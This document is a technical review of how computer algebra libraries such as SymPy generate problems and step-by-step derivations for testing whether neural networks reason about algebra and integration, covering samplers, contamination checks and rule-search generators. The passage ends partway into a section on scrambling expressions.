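# Computer-generated algebra derivations as a test of whether neural models reason

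## Why check the steps and not only the answer

A neural network can learn algebra from examples, without anyone programming in the rules. It is hard to judge from its answers whether such a network reasons, because a network that had learned well enough what answers look like would often give the same ones. A stricter test is to have the network write out its working and check every line. Computer algebra libraries, programs that manipulate formulas as symbols rather than rounded numbers, make this test easy to run because they can generate unlimited algebra problems and supply the intermediate lines of each.

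Interest in the question grew after Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, trained a network to produce the integral of a function or the solution of a differential equation without any intermediate steps. Integration is a demanding test. Differentiating a function means following a few mechanical rules, but integrating it (finding a function whose derivative is the given one) requires recognizing which of many methods applies. The full description of the standard algorithm runs to more than 100 pages.

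### Formulas as sequences of symbols

Lample and Charton used a transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of symbols and outputs another, one symbol at a time, by computing a probability for each possible next symbol. Lample and Charton treated integration as a kind of translation, with the function as the source sentence and its integral as the target sentence, so each formula had to be written as a sequence.

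An expression tree shows the structure of a formula such as x × (x + 1) + 1. The operation performed last, the plus sign on the right, is at the top, with two branches below it, a multiplication sign and the number 1. The multiplication sign branches into x and another plus sign, which branches into x and 1. Formulas are usually written in infix notation, which puts each operator between the things it joins and needs brackets to show what belongs together. Prefix notation puts each operator in front of the things it joins, so the same formula becomes + × x + x 1 1, which is shorter because it needs no brackets. Lample and Charton trained their network on prefix sequences.

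Most of this work uses SymPy, an open-source computer algebra library for Python (Meurer et al., 2017). SymPy keeps the square root of 8 exact, whereas ordinary Python returns a decimal approximation that begins 2.828. It also leaves a formula as the user typed it until the user asks for an operation, so it stores x × (x + 1) + 1 and x² + x + 1 as different trees, although they denote the same polynomial.

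Such expressions are easier to compare in a normal form, which is one agreed way of writing each of them. The usual normal form for a polynomial is a sum of monomials (numbers times powers of the variables) with like terms collected and the monomials in a fixed order. The normal form of the example is x² + x + 1. Two polynomials are equal exactly when their normal forms match. Formulas in general have no such normal form, and Meurer and colleagues warn that "simplification" has no rigorous mathematical definition.

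A network's training distribution is the range of problems that its training source produces, with their relative frequencies. If the test problems have the same distribution, a high score shows only that the network can handle new problems of a familiar kind. An earlier benchmark of computer-generated school mathematics, introduced in *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* (Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues, 2019), has some tests that repeat the question types of the training set and others that use larger numbers or longer chains of operations. It also marked only final answers, which had to match the stored answers character for character.

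### What the integration result left open

For integration, Lample and Charton generated 80 million training pairs, half of them by differentiating random functions and using each derivative as the problem and the original function as the answer. Allowed one answer per problem, the network solved between 93.6% and 98.4% of the test problems, depending on how they had been generated. On a smaller set of 500 integrals, it solved 98.4%, while the commercial program Mathematica solved 84.0% with 30 seconds per problem. The network did less well on differential equations. On second-order equations, the harder kind, a single answer was right 43.0% of the time. The score rose to 81.2% when Lample and Charton counted a problem as solved if any of the network's 50 best candidates was right.

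SymPy did this checking, not the network. In principle, an integral is simple to check by differentiating the candidate and seeing whether the result is the original function. The check could therefore confirm an answer without any working, but it did not show how the network had arrived at it. Quanta Magazine's *Symbolic Mathematics Finally Yields to Neural Networks* (2020) quoted Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, who hoped that experiments with varied expressions would let researchers "truly learn the reasoning, instead of just the answer".

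Some of the evidence suggested that the network did more than imitate. One version, trained only on functions that SymPy can integrate, integrated some that SymPy cannot. For one differential equation, the network's top ten candidate solutions were all valid and all written differently, although nobody had trained it to find equivalent forms. But the version trained on SymPy's integrals solved only 17.2% of the problems made by differentiation, even with 50 candidates for each. A version trained on problems made by differentiation failed on functions as simple as x⁵ sin(x). According to Lample and Charton, this version had learned that integration tends to shorten expressions, which is true of its training data but not of integration in general.

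Davis (2019) drew a harsher conclusion in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration*, comparing the system to the worst possible calculus student, one who has learned none of the rules but has looked at 80 million examples and has a feeling for what integrals look like. He pointed out that the comparison with Mathematica used only problems made by differentiation, which are mostly very long functions with much shorter integrals. He also gave the example of sin²(e^(e^x)) + cos²(e^(e^x)), which looks complicated but equals 1 everywhere, so its integral is x. Charton confirmed to him that the system did no such simplification and would not have solved problems like this.

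Davis argued from the design of the system. Welleck, West and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, took the trained network itself and gave it problems close to those it could already solve. A few of its answers:

| Function | Correct integral | The network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 26x⁴² | (26/43)x⁴³ | (26/43)x⁴³ |
| 88x⁴² | (88/43)x⁴³ | 8x⁴³ |
| x²⁰⁹ | (1/210)x²¹⁰ | (1/210)x²¹⁰ |
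| x⁷⁶⁴ | (1/765)x⁷⁶⁵ | (1/765)x⁷⁶⁵ |
| x²⁰⁹ + x⁷⁶⁴ | (1/210)x²¹⁰ + (1/765)x⁷⁶⁵ | (1/205)x²⁰⁵ |

The failure on the sum is partly excusable, because over 99% of the positive integers in the training data lay between 1 and 100, so exponents like 209 and 764 were rare. But both numbers in 88x⁴² fall within that range, and the network's first answer was wrong for 45.5% of functions of the form kx⁴² with k no larger than 100. Welleck and colleagues also tested sums, whose integrals are the sums of the integrals of their terms, one of the first rules a calculus student learns. They added together held-out problems that the network had solved individually, keeping the sums within the lengths it had trained on. The network failed on 15.0% of the sums of two problems and 79.2% of the sums of four.

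The oddest errors involve constants. The integral of −136 is −136x, but the network's output was x² − x(x + 130) + 2x, which simplifies to −128x. A procedure that applied the rule for constants would not need these extra terms.

High test accuracy, then, did not mean that the network had learned the rules of integration. It is harder to say what it had learned instead, in large part because it gave its answers without intermediate steps. From (1/205)x²⁰⁵ alone, we cannot tell whether the network failed to split the sum, split it and then lost a term, or did something unlike either.

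### Rewriting in one jump

The same difficulty affects an experiment on much simpler algebra. Piotrowski, Urban and colleagues (2019), in *Can Neural Networks Learn Symbolic Rewriting?*, tested whether translation networks can learn to replace an expression with an equal one. Their networks were LSTMs, an older design than the transformer.

One of the two data sets came from automated proofs about an algebraic structure, and each example applied one rule once. Where a rule had more than 1,000 training examples, the network applied it correctly to between 79% and 90% of new expressions. In the other data set, the network had to convert polynomials from an arbitrary form to the normal form in one step, for instance from x × (x + 1) + 1 to x² + x + 1. Accuracy was 99.2% for polynomials in one variable with only addition, multiplication and the constants 0 and 1. It fell to 71.8% with three variables,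 powers and the constant 2.

Piotrowski and colleagues also examined the wrong answers. Almost all of them were well-formed polynomials, and between 18% and 64%, depending on the data set, were wrong only in their constants. This hints that arithmetic is the weak point but doesn't establish it. Putting a polynomial into normal form takes many operations, so a coefficient that is too small at the end may come from a wrong multiplication, a wrong addition or a dropped term.

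They later examined Lample and Charton's data too, and found a reason to distrust even the correct answers. In one of the three integration test sets, only 1,895 of 7,777 problems were absent from the training set, ignoring the values and signs of constants. The training set contained the rest in nearly the same form.

### Three things "the model reasons" can mean

Someone who says that a model reasons about algebra may be making any of three claims:

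1. The answer is correct.
2. The derivation the model writes is valid: each line follows from the problem and the earlier lines by the rules of the task.
3. The derivation is faithful: it reflects the computation by which the model reached its answer.

A derivation here is the full sequence of lines from the starting expression to its final form. Suppose a model has to put x × (x + 1) + 1 into normal form. If it writes only x² + x + 1, one can check only the answer. If it first writes x² + 1 + 1, as if x times 1 were 1, and then x² + x + 1, the two errors cancel and the answer is correct, but the derivation is not valid. If the middle line is instead (x² + x) + 1, the derivation is valid, and since it ends in the normal form, the answer must be correct too.

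A derivation can be valid without being faithful to the computation inside the network that produced the answer. A model that had memorised the answer could still write (x² + x) + 1 before it, simply because similar lines usually appear there in its training data. The derivation would be valid but would show nothing about where the answer came from. A derivation can also be faithful but invalid, as when a model's internal computation turns x times 1 into 1 and the model writes that down. A computer algebra library can check validity line by line, but the written lines alone are not enough to determine whether a derivation is faithful.

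The results of Lample and Charton and of Piotrowski and colleagues directly show only how often the answers are correct. Language models have since made the validity of the steps a practical concern, because they write them out. Shafiq, England and Zaidi (2026), in *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra*, note that when such models integrate a function, they produce the steps directly, with nothing to validate them. They contrast this with a 2024 system in which a network only recommends the next integration rule. The system detects when a rule does not apply, so a bad recommendation wastes time but never produces a false line. A language model's derivation has no such guarantee, so someone has to check it.

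### Simplifying polynomials step by step

In *Analyzing the Nuances of Transformers' Polynomial Simplification Abilities*, Agarwal, Aditya and Goyal (2021) trained models to write out the steps of a simplification. They objected that training a network to give the answer in one shot leaves its internal mechanism unclear, and they chose a task simple enough for every step to have a definite right answer. The model starts with a sum of products of factors, where each factor is itself a sum of monomials. It simplifies the factors, multiplies them out within each product and adds the products together, until it reaches an ordered sum of monomials. It learns to turn one line into the next, and feeding each output back in as the new input produces a whole derivation. Agarwal and colleagues also trained models to go straight to the final form of the same kind of polynomial, to compare the two approaches.

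Polynomials suit this purpose better than integrals because every polynomial has a normal form that a mechanical procedure can find. A random function often has no integral that can be written in familiar functions, and when it does, finding it may take a lot of searching.

Agarwal and colleagues call such a derivation a "proof", meaning a chain of algebraic rewriting steps in which each line equals the one before. They do not mean a proof in a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks each inference against the rules of a formal logic.

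## How the starting expressions are sampled

Agarwal and colleagues generated the starting expressions with a sampler, a program that draws problems at random. It produces only sums of products of the kind already described, with positive whole numbers as coefficients, as in (5x² + x) × 3x + (2x + 3x) × 4. They excluded deeper nesting, such as a product of sums inside a factor, because it would make a single correct sequence of steps hard to define.

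Agarwal and colleagues limit both the pieces of each polynomial and the results, because multiplying out a few factors with large coefficients soon gives very large numbers and very long lines. Any such polynomial has a normal form, so in principle the sampler could keep every draw without these limits.

### Building a product factor by factor

The sampler first sets overall limits by drawing the variables (one or two), the number of products, and the highest degree allowed for any term of the final form. The degree of a monomial is the sum of its exponents, so x²y has degree 3. The sampler then combines terms into factors, factors into products, and products into the whole polynomial.

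The routine BuildProduct makes each product. It draws a number of factors and calls a second routine, BuildFactor, for each of them. BuildFactor draws the number of terms, then a degree and a coefficient for each term. All these draws must stay within two limits, a fixed limit that applies to every factor and a running limit that depends on what the earlier factors have used.

After each factor, BuildProduct multiplies together everything it has built so far and updates the running limits. It subtracts the degree of the new factor from the degree that was left. It divides the permitted number of terms by the number of terms in the product so far, and the permitted coefficient by the largest coefficient so far. With a degree limit of 6, at most 8 terms and coefficients up to 40 per product, a run might go like this:

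| Factor drawn | Product so far | Degree left | Terms left | Largest coefficient left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 1 | 6 | 8 | 40 |
| 5x² + x | 5x² + x | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3x | 15x³ + 3x² | 3 | 4 | 2 |

The last entry is 40 divided by 15, rounded down. A third factor could be 2x + 1, which would make the product 30x⁴ + 21x³ + 3x², still within all the limits.

The first factor has the widest range of possible degrees and coefficients, so both tend to shrink from one factor to the next. Agarwal and colleagues shuffle the factors at the end so that a model cannot learn this order. The factors are still not independent after shuffling, because a large coefficient in one goes with small coefficients in the others.

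### Why the sampler must reject some draws

The running limits do not catch everything. Suppose the first factor is 5x² + 5x. Its largest coefficient is 5, which leaves coefficients up to 8, so BuildFactor may draw 8x + 8. The product is

(5x² + 5x)(8x + 8) = 40x³ + 40x² + 40x² + 40x = 40x³ + 80x² + 40x,

and 80 is twice the limit. The running limit guarantees that no single multiplication of two terms gives more than 40, but two of the results are multiples of x² and add up. The sampler has to reject the product.

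If the factors are 5x² + x and 8x + 1 instead, the product is 40x³ + 13x² + x, which passes. The draws that fail tend to have several large coefficients, so collecting like terms means adding large numbers. Rejection therefore leaves fewer of these problems in the test set than random draws alone would give.

To see what happens without rejection, Agarwal and colleagues added a setting named No Backtrack, whose limits are so high that no draw can break them. A factor in this setting has coefficients up to 5. The limits fit a worst case in which BuildFactor draws three terms with the same power, for example 5x³ + 5x³ + 5x³, which collect to 15x³. Three such factors multiply to 15³ = 3,375 times x⁹, and three such products add up to 10,125 times x⁹. These are the six settings, each of which comes in a version with one variable and a version with two:

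| Setting | Largest coefficient in the polynomial, a product, a factor | Highest degree in the polynomial, a factor | Most terms in a simplified product, a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small coefficients | 60, 20, 5 | 6, 3 | 8, 3 |
| Medium coefficients (default) | 120, 40, 8 | 6, 3 | 8, 3 |
| Large coefficients | 300, 100, 10 | 6, 3 | 8, 3 |
| Medium degree | 120, 40, 8 | 12, 5 | 8, 3 |
| Medium terms | 120, 40, 8 | 6, 3 | 20, 4 |
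| No Backtrack | 10,125, 3,375, 5 | 9, 3 | 27, 3 |

The first three settings differ only in the coefficients, so a drop in accuracy from one to the next is clearly due to the coefficients. The last two rows are harder to interpret because Medium terms also allows up to five products and four factors per product, and No Backtrack changes several limits at once.

Another way to keep coefficients small is to change the arithmetic. Kera, Arakawa and Sato (2025), in *CALT*, trained transformers to multiply polynomials in two variables. In one version of the task, they replaced every coefficient by its remainder after division by 7, so that 3 times 5 gives 1. No coefficient can then grow, and the sampler needs no limit on the result. But the task was no longer the same. The success rate was 81.2% with ordinary integers and 31.7% with remainders, which fits earlier findings that transformers struggle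 with this kind of arithmetic. (The comparison is not quite clean, since the integer version drew its coefficients only from −2 to 2.)

### Keeping test problems out of the training data

Agarwal and colleagues generate training problems continuously while the model learns, so there is no fixed training set to compare with the test set. They therefore generate the test problems first and store the final form of each. The sampler then simplifies every training problem it draws and checks that the result is not on the stored list.

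This is stricter than comparing the starting expressions. The expressions 2x × (3x + 1) + x × 4 and 3x × (2x + 2) look different, but both simplify to 6x² + 6x. A model trained on one of them could have memorized the final form of the other.

The test sets can still contain near-duplicates of training problems. When Piotrowski and colleagues replaced all constants with a placeholder, only 58% of the test problems in their easiest polynomial dataset were still absent from the training set, compared with 92% in the best case. They also found that 5% to 15% of their test problems matched a training problem except for the names of the variables, but removing these lowered accuracy by only 1% to 2%. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, almost every final form in the test set must have a counterpart in training that differs only in its coefficients, because a polynomial in one variable with degree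 up to 6 has at most seven terms and therefore only 127 possible combinations of powers. This matters less than it would for integrals, because this task mostly consists of computing the coefficients.

Saxton and colleagues limited the probability of generating any particular test question, because their school mathematics problems are written in English and comparing questions could miss the same problem in different words. Their generator gives no test question a probability above one in 100 million. The training set for each question type has 2 million questions, so the chance that a test question is among them is at most 2 million divided by 100 million, or 2%. A generator can meet such a limit by drawing enough numbers from large enough sets. For example, if a question contains four integers, each drawn evenly from 100 possibilities, any particular combination has a probability of one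 in 100 million.

### Estimating how many problems there are

If the sampler could produce only a few million different polynomials, a model might see nearly all of them in training. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the number of possible problems by drawing two large samples and counting the problems that appeared in both. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

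If there are X equally likely problems and the samples have sizes S₁ and S₂, the expected number of matches, or collisions, is

R = S₁ × S₂ / X.

Solving for X gives the estimate. For one variable and small coefficients, Agarwal and colleagues estimated 104 million starting polynomials from two samples of 5 million each, which implies about 240,000 collisions. The largest estimate is 1.73 billion, for two variables and medium terms.

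The formula assumes that all problems are equally likely, but each polynomial of degree 3 is sampled more often than each polynomial of degree 6. This is because the sampler chooses both degrees with the same probability, although there are far more polynomials of degree 6. A given polynomial of degree 3 is therefore more likely to be in both samples. In general, the expected number of collisions is S₁ × S₂ times the sum of the squared probabilities, and this sum is smallest when all probabilities are equal. Uneven sampling thus produces extra collisions, so the formula underestimates the number of problems.

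Suppose there are 100 problems, but half of all draws are spread evenly over 10 of them and the other half evenly over the remaining 90. The sum of the squared probabilities is about 0.028 instead of 0.01, so the estimate is 36 problems. This is why Agarwal and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds. Such imbalance is common in this kind of data. In *Learning neuro-symbolic convergent term rewriting systems* (2025), for example, the groups of simpler formulas contain fewer different formulas, but training draws on each group with equal probability.

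Agarwal and colleagues report that there are often at least 25 times as many possible starting polynomials as training examples their models needed. The margin is much smaller for final forms, since many starting polynomials share the same final form. With one variable and small coefficients, there are an estimated 8.24 million final forms, and the models that predicted only the final form trained on about 5 million examples. Even if the true number of final forms is much higher, many of the test answers would probably have appeared in the training data without the check on final forms.

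### Integrals, forward and backward

Integration problems also need answers, but Lample and Charton first had to generate random functions. A simple method, which Piotrowski and colleagues used for their polynomials, is to pick a symbol at random, stop if it is a number or a variable, and otherwise repeat the procedure for each branch below the operator. According to Lample and Charton, simple methods like this tend to favor deep trees over broad ones. They instead weighted each choice by the number of trees it leaves possible, so that every shape is equally likely. For example, three operators that each take two inputs can form five differently shaped trees. In two of the five, the left branch below the top operator is a single number or variable, so the sampler ends that branch with probability 2/5.

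Three methods turn the random functions into integration problems. Forward generation uses a function as the problem and computes its integral with SymPy, discarding the function if SymPy fails. Backward generation uses the function as the answer and differentiates it to get the problem. The third method uses integration by parts, which derives one integral from another. For example, if the dataset already contains the integral of sin(x), this method also gives the integral of x cos(x), which is x sin(x) + cos(x).

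| Method | Average length of the problem, in symbols | Average length of the integral, in symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 18.9 | 49.6 |
| Backward | 70.2 | 21.3 |
| By parts | 17.5 | 26.4 |

Backward problems are long because differentiation usually makes a nested function longer. Davis gives the example of sin(sin(sin(sin(x)))), whose derivative is a product of four cosines, three of them with sines nested inside. Backward generation is also very unlikely to produce some simple problems, such as x³ sin(x). Its integral contains 15 operators, and a random draw will almost never produce exactly that function. Forward generation leaves out any problem SymPy can't solve, and SymPy solved just 30% of the backward test problems.

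The network trained only on backward data solved 27.5% of the forward problems, even with 50 candidate answers for each. Adding the by-parts data raised this to 56.1%, and adding forward data as well raised it to 94.3%. Lample and Charton concluded that such low scores came from how the data was generated and that more varied data would fix them.

Barket, England and Gerhard (2023), in *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions*, doubt this because a network trained on all the data may simply have learned both sets of patterns. The 94.3% doesn't rule that out, since the test problems came from the same generators as the training problems. Their own generator builds on the Risch algorithm, the standard integration procedure, which includes conditions for whether a function has an integral in familiar functions. The generator constructs functions that meet these conditions, so every one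 has such an integral. Adjustable settings keep the lengths of the problems and answers from following a single pattern.

Davis lists other kinds of problems missing from the tests. The generators would not produce the sum of a typical forward problem and a typical backward problem. The program that differentiates functions probably writes the factors of a derivative in a fixed order, and nobody had tested whether the network depended on that order. Every test problem also had an answer. If a function had no integral in terms of familiar functions, the network would still write one down, whereas Mathematica would give up or run out of time. Davis therefore restated the result much more narrowly, saying that the network beats Mathematica on very complex functions of x whose integral is much shorter and contains no constants other than the integers from −5 to 5.

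Backward generation can still be the only practical choice. Kera, Ishihara and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to compute Gröbner bases*, trained transformers to simplify systems of polynomial equations into a standard form, the Gröbner basis. Computing this form can take an extremely long time, so they drew Gröbner bases at random and turned each into a more complicated system with the same solutions. They knew how to do this only for certain classes of systems. They aimed for high accuracy within such a class, arguing that no transformer could solve the general problem efficiently.

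### School problems with adjustable difficulty

Saxton and colleagues also work backward from the answer for most question types, but they do so to avoid questions that are trivial or impossibly hard. A random pair of linear equations rarely has whole-number solutions, and a random arithmetic expression often comes out as zero or a very large number.

The limit on probability also sets the difficulty, because a question can only be improbable if it contains enough numbers from wide enough ranges. The limit is always one in 100 million for test questions, but it typically varies between one in 1,000 and one in 10 billion for training questions, so the model trains on easy and hard examples of each type.

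Saxton and colleagues call the tests that stay within the training range interpolation and the harder ones extrapolation. Their transformer answered 76% of the interpolation questions correctly and 50% of the extrapolation questions. The two figures are not directly comparable, since only some question types have an extrapolation version. The results for individual question types are more informative. The models could add and subtract larger numbers than they had seen in training, but failed completely when there were more numbers to add. Agarwal and colleagues' settings similarly allow a model to be trained under one set of limits and tested under another.

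### What the sampler decides in advance

All coefficients in Agarwal and colleagues' starting polynomials are positive, so terms never cancel and products such as (x + 1)(x − 1) never appear. A model could get every derivation right without being able to handle a minus sign, because the test score is an average over only the kinds of problems that the sampler can produce.

Using collected problems instead of random ones does not remove the difficulty. Shafiq and colleagues describe a popular collection where the task is to choose the order in which an algorithm should process three variables. One of the six possible orders is the best choice far more often than the others, and research before 2023 overlooked this. A model could do well by learning to prefer that order. Collections do give some idea of what people want to solve. The test suite of the commercial program Maple grew partly out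 of bug reports and requests from users. Barket and colleagues found 8,174 suitable integrals in it, too few to train a large network. The functions have 2.59 operands on average and their integrals 6.52, so the solutions tend to be longer than the problems, as in forward problems and unlike the backward ones used in the comparison with Mathematica.

The sampler also determines how much each problem affects the score. Saxton and colleagues tested their trained models on sums of ones. The models answered correctly for up to six ones, but answered 6 for seven ones, even though sums of seven numbers were well within the training range and the models could add longer lists of much larger numbers. A sampler that draws each number at random will almost never produce seven ones in a row, so a model can fail on this sum with no visible effect on its score.

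## How a computer algebra library produces correct steps

The sampler supplies only the first line of a derivation. To produce the other lines, a generator can apply operations in a fixed order or at random, search for rules that solve the problem, or start from a simple expression and make it more complicated. In each case a computer algebra library does the algebra, so researchers often call the steps correct by construction. That claim is close to a guarantee for polynomials, but it needs several qualifications for formulas with functions such as sine or the exponential.

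### A fixed schedule

Agarwal and colleagues apply their three operations in a fixed order, so every line has only one correct successor. The factor steps, such as turning 2x + 3x into 5x, come first, then the multiplication steps and finally the sum steps. Here is their own example, with x and y in place of x₁ and x₂:

| Line | Expression | Step that produced it |
|---|---|---|
| P₀ | 2y² × (3y¹ + 4) + (5x² + x¹y¹) × 3x¹ × 2 | none (starting expression) |
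| P₁ | 2y² × (3y + 4) + (5x² + x¹y¹) × 3x¹ × 2 | factor step on the first product |
| P₂ | 2y² × (3y + 4) + (5x² + xy) × 3x × 2 | factor step on the second product |
| P₃ | (6y³ + 8y²) + (5x² + xy) × 3x × 2 | multiplication step on the first product |
| P₄ | (6y³ + 8y²) + (30x³ + 6x²y) | multiplication step on the second product |
| P₅ | 30x³ + 6y³ + 6x²y + 8y² | sum step |

The factor steps have little to do in this example because no factor contains like terms. They only remove the exponents of 1. The step to P₃ needs two multiplications, 2y² × 3y = 6y³ and 2y² × 4 = 8y². The step to P₄ multiplies three factors at once, so 5x² × 3x × 2 gives 30x³ and xy × 3x × 2 gives 6x²y. The two products have no like terms in common either, so the sum step just removes the brackets and reorders the terms. (In strict lexicographic order, with higher powers of x first, 6x²y would come before 6y³. The order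 does not affect the value.)

Agarwal and colleagues also generate a finer version of each derivation, in which each step only simplifies one term, multiplies two factors or adds two products. The step from P₃ to P₄ then takes two lines. Multiplying from the left turns the second product into (15x³ + 3x²y) × 2 and then into 30x³ + 6x²y.

The output is a list of lines, and each pair of consecutive lines is one training example. According to Agarwal and colleagues, generating the lines with SymPy ensures that every step is valid. This is easy to confirm for polynomials, because SymPy can compute each line's normal form, and all six must be the same.

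### Stopping SymPy from simplifying too early

P₀ is awkward to store in SymPy. The library mostly leaves formulas as the user typed them, but it makes some simplifications as soon as it builds an expression. SymPy's glossary gives the example of x + x, which immediately becomes 2x. In an introduction to SymPy expressions, the user types x − y + 17 + y − 16 + sin(π) and gets x + 1. With P₀, SymPy would drop the exponents of 1 and combine 3x × 2 into 6x before the generator could record those steps.

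These simplifications help most users, since they make equal expressions more likely to look the same. But Aaron Meurer, the first author of the paper describing SymPy, thinks that automatic simplification is often a bad idea. In *Automatic Simplification*, he sets four conditions for an automatic rule. It must be correct, always make the expression simpler, take very little computation, and be so trivial that nobody would ever want to switch it off. Even the rule that turns x + x into 2x fails the last condition when a program generates derivations, because the derivation needs the unsimplified line.

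The usual remedy is to build the expression with the option evaluate=False. In an example from the companion note *Unevaluated Expressions*, SymPy normally stores 3 × 4 as 12, but with this option it stores a tree with a multiplication sign at the top and the numbers 3 and 4 below. However, in *Preventing an expression from evaluating* (2013), Meurer warned that some parts of SymPy did not support the option. The option also applies only to the operation being built, so a later operation on the same expression can still trigger the simplification.

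A generator can avoid the problem by keeping the parts of an expression separate until it needs them. For instance, Agarwal and colleagues' BuildProduct routine returns a list of factors, and SymPy does not multiply the items in a list.

The generator also has to record each line without losing its structure. Ordinary printed formulas can lose it because SymPy may print terms in a different order from the one in which it stores them. SymPy's srepr function prints the whole expression tree instead, so 3 × 4 becomes Mul(Integer(3), Integer(4)). A program can turn this text into a prefix sequence for a model or change only one part of the tree. However, if the program loads the text back into SymPy in the normal way, the product becomes 12 again.

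### Applying operations at random

A fixed schedule works only for problems with a known solution method. Meadows, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *A Symbolic Framework for Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning and Generalisation with Transformers*, wanted derivations that include calculus and substitution, as in physics or engineering. Their generator starts with an equation, applies randomly chosen operations and treats the final equation as the result, so it doesn't need a problem to solve.

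The input is an alphabet of symbols and a set of 18 operators:

- Two introduce a new equation, either from scratch or by giving a new name to an expression that has already appeared.
- Seven need one earlier equation. They take the cosine, sine, exponential or logarithm of both sides, expand brackets, or evaluate a derivative or an integral.
- Nine need a second input as well. They add, subtract, multiply, divide, raise to a power, differentiate, integrate, or substitute one side of an equation for the other, in either direction.

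The generator makes the first equation, called a premise, by applying a few operators to random letters and setting the result equal to a new function, as in Q(x) = log(x). For every later line, it draws an operator and an earlier equation. If the operator needs a second input, the generator draws one from the numbers, variables and expressions used so far. SymPy applies the operator, and the generator stores the result with an annotation that lists the operator, the number of the earlier equation and any second input.

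A later paper by the same group, Meadows, Valentino and Freitas (2023), in *Controlling Equational Reasoning in Large Language Models with Prompt Interventions*, contains a problem that starts from q(a) = eᵃ and ends at e^G(a) = 1. The operators can get from one to the other like this, with q′ for the derivative of q:

| Line | Equation | Annotation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | q(a) = eᵃ | premise |
| 2 | q′(a) = (eᵃ)′ | differentiate, line 1, a |
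| 3 | q′(a) = eᵃ | evaluate derivatives, line 2 |
| 4 | −eᵃ + q′(a) = 0 | subtract, line 3, eᵃ |
| 5 | G(a) = −eᵃ + q′(a) | new name for an earlier expression |
| 6 | G(a) = 0 | substitute, line 5, line 4 |
| 7 | e^G(a) = 1 | exponential, line 6 |

Each of these lines is a new equation that follows from earlier ones, sometimes from two of them, whereas P₀ to P₅ are rewritings of one expression. Line 6 follows from lines 4 and 5, so a reader needs both to check it, and the annotation identifies them.

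Random choices often produce equations that aren't useful, so the generator rejects equations longer than 250 characters, equations with the same expression on both sides, and some results of integration. Hundreds of attempted steps may fail during a single derivation. The generator also favors recent equations. With the default settings, it is twice as likely to choose the last of three equations as the first. Meadows and colleagues compare this to how mathematicians work, mostly with their latest results but sometimes with older ones.

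Generating 100 derivations with an average of six equations took 71 minutes on a mid-range laptop, or about 7 seconds per step. Some contained irrelevant steps, where the generator derived an equation it never used. In their later paper, Meadows and colleagues removed these steps by checking which lines depend on which. They also made the generator about 15 times faster by putting time limits on some operations and accepting derivations longer than the target length. They used it to produce 30,000 problems with about 160,000 steps in total.

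### Searching for rules that solve the problem

Integration has a definite goal but no fixed sequence of steps. SymPy's function integral_steps tries to solve an integral roughly as a student would. It tries rules in a set order until one applies. If the rule leaves simpler integrals, it does the same with each of them, and if a choice leads nowhere, it goes back and tries another. Given a function, it returns the nested set of rules that solved the integral. For x² + 2x, this is the sum rule, which contains the power rule for x² and the constant-multiple rule for 2x, which in turn contains the power rule for x.

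Sometimes several rules work. To integrate e^(arctan x)/(1 + x²), one can substitute u = e^(arctan x), which leaves the integral of 1, or u = arctan x, which leaves the integral of eᵘ. SymPy returns both. The search can also fail or run forever, so a generator needs a time limit.

Sharma, Nagpal and Balın (2023), in *SIRD*, used integral_steps to build a dataset of two million steps. They took functions from Lample and Charton's forward data, whose integrals SymPy had already found by another method. They modified integral_steps to record each function it processed and the rule it applied, along with the expression needed for any substitution or integration by parts. One integral gave several examples, and they removed the duplicates.

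Some of the 24 rules are much more common than others. The rules for sums and constant multiples make up about 60% of the examples, while the rule for exponentials appears twice. Removing duplicates probably explains much of this, because sums come in endless varieties but the integral of eˣ is always the same problem. A model can therefore get a high average score on the dataset with hardly any practice on some basic rules.

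Sharma and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next rule, then used its predictions to set the order in which integral_steps tries the rules. The search explored 16.7 branches on average instead of 94.2, and solved slightly more of the forward test problems (95.93% compared with 95.47%).

Ünsal, Gehr and Vechev (2024), in *AlphaIntegrator*, gave the model more to decide. It has to choose the part of the expression to change, the action to take and any details the action needs, such as what to substitute. A separate program, which they call a symbolic engine, then carries out the action or leaves the expression unchanged if the action is not valid. In one example, the model substitutes y for log x in

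∫ x(4x + log x − 2) dx.

The engine replaces x by eʸ and dx by eʸ dy, which gives

∫ (y + 4eʸ − 2)e²ʸ dy.

To get training data, Ünsal and colleagues generated about five million random functions, solved those they could with SymPy's step-by-step integrator, and translated the solutions into actions for their engine. They obtained more solutions through integration by parts, applying the rule to a new integral and then adding the known steps for the integral that remained. The final dataset has 4.9 million expressions and 42.5 million steps. Solutions average 8.7 steps, and the longest has 53.

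The trained model solved 87.3% of 10,000 test problems, while SymPy's step-by-step integrator solved 83.3%. SymPy failed to integrate some short expressions, such as 1/cos(x) and x cosh(x). A model trained on a generator's steps can thus solve problems that the generator cannot, as long as the kinds of steps needed appeared in its training data and the generator only failed to combine them.

A model does not need to learn from SymPy's choices. John, Barket and England, in *Replacing Heuristic Ordering with Learned Policies for Symbolic Integration*, trained one by trial and error on 50,000 functions without any recorded steps. The model ranks 24 rules, SymPy applies them, and the reward depends on whether the integration succeeds and how efficiently. Invalid rules incur a small penalty and wrong final answers a large one. The model needed 76.6% fewer calls to the integration function than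 SymPy's own ordering. But the model, SymPy and a model trained on Sharma and colleagues' data each solved less than half of an independent set of 1,832 textbook and research problems. John and colleagues attribute the low success rate to the small number of rules; the program that the problem set was written for has more than 6,700.

Commercial software works similarly. *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms* (2025) describes how Maple's integrator tries its methods in an order that mathematicians have tuned over decades. Some methods have a guard, a quick test that lets the integrator skip the method if it cannot apply.

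### Scrambling a simple expression

A search for simplification steps may fail because simplifying is hard. It is easier to start with a simple expression, make it more complicated, and reverse the steps. For example, factoring x out of the first two terms of x² + x + 1 gives x(x + 1) + 1, and multiplying out the bracket reverses this. Shih (2026), in *Learning to Unscramble*, generated whole derivations this way for two kinds of expressions from particle physics.

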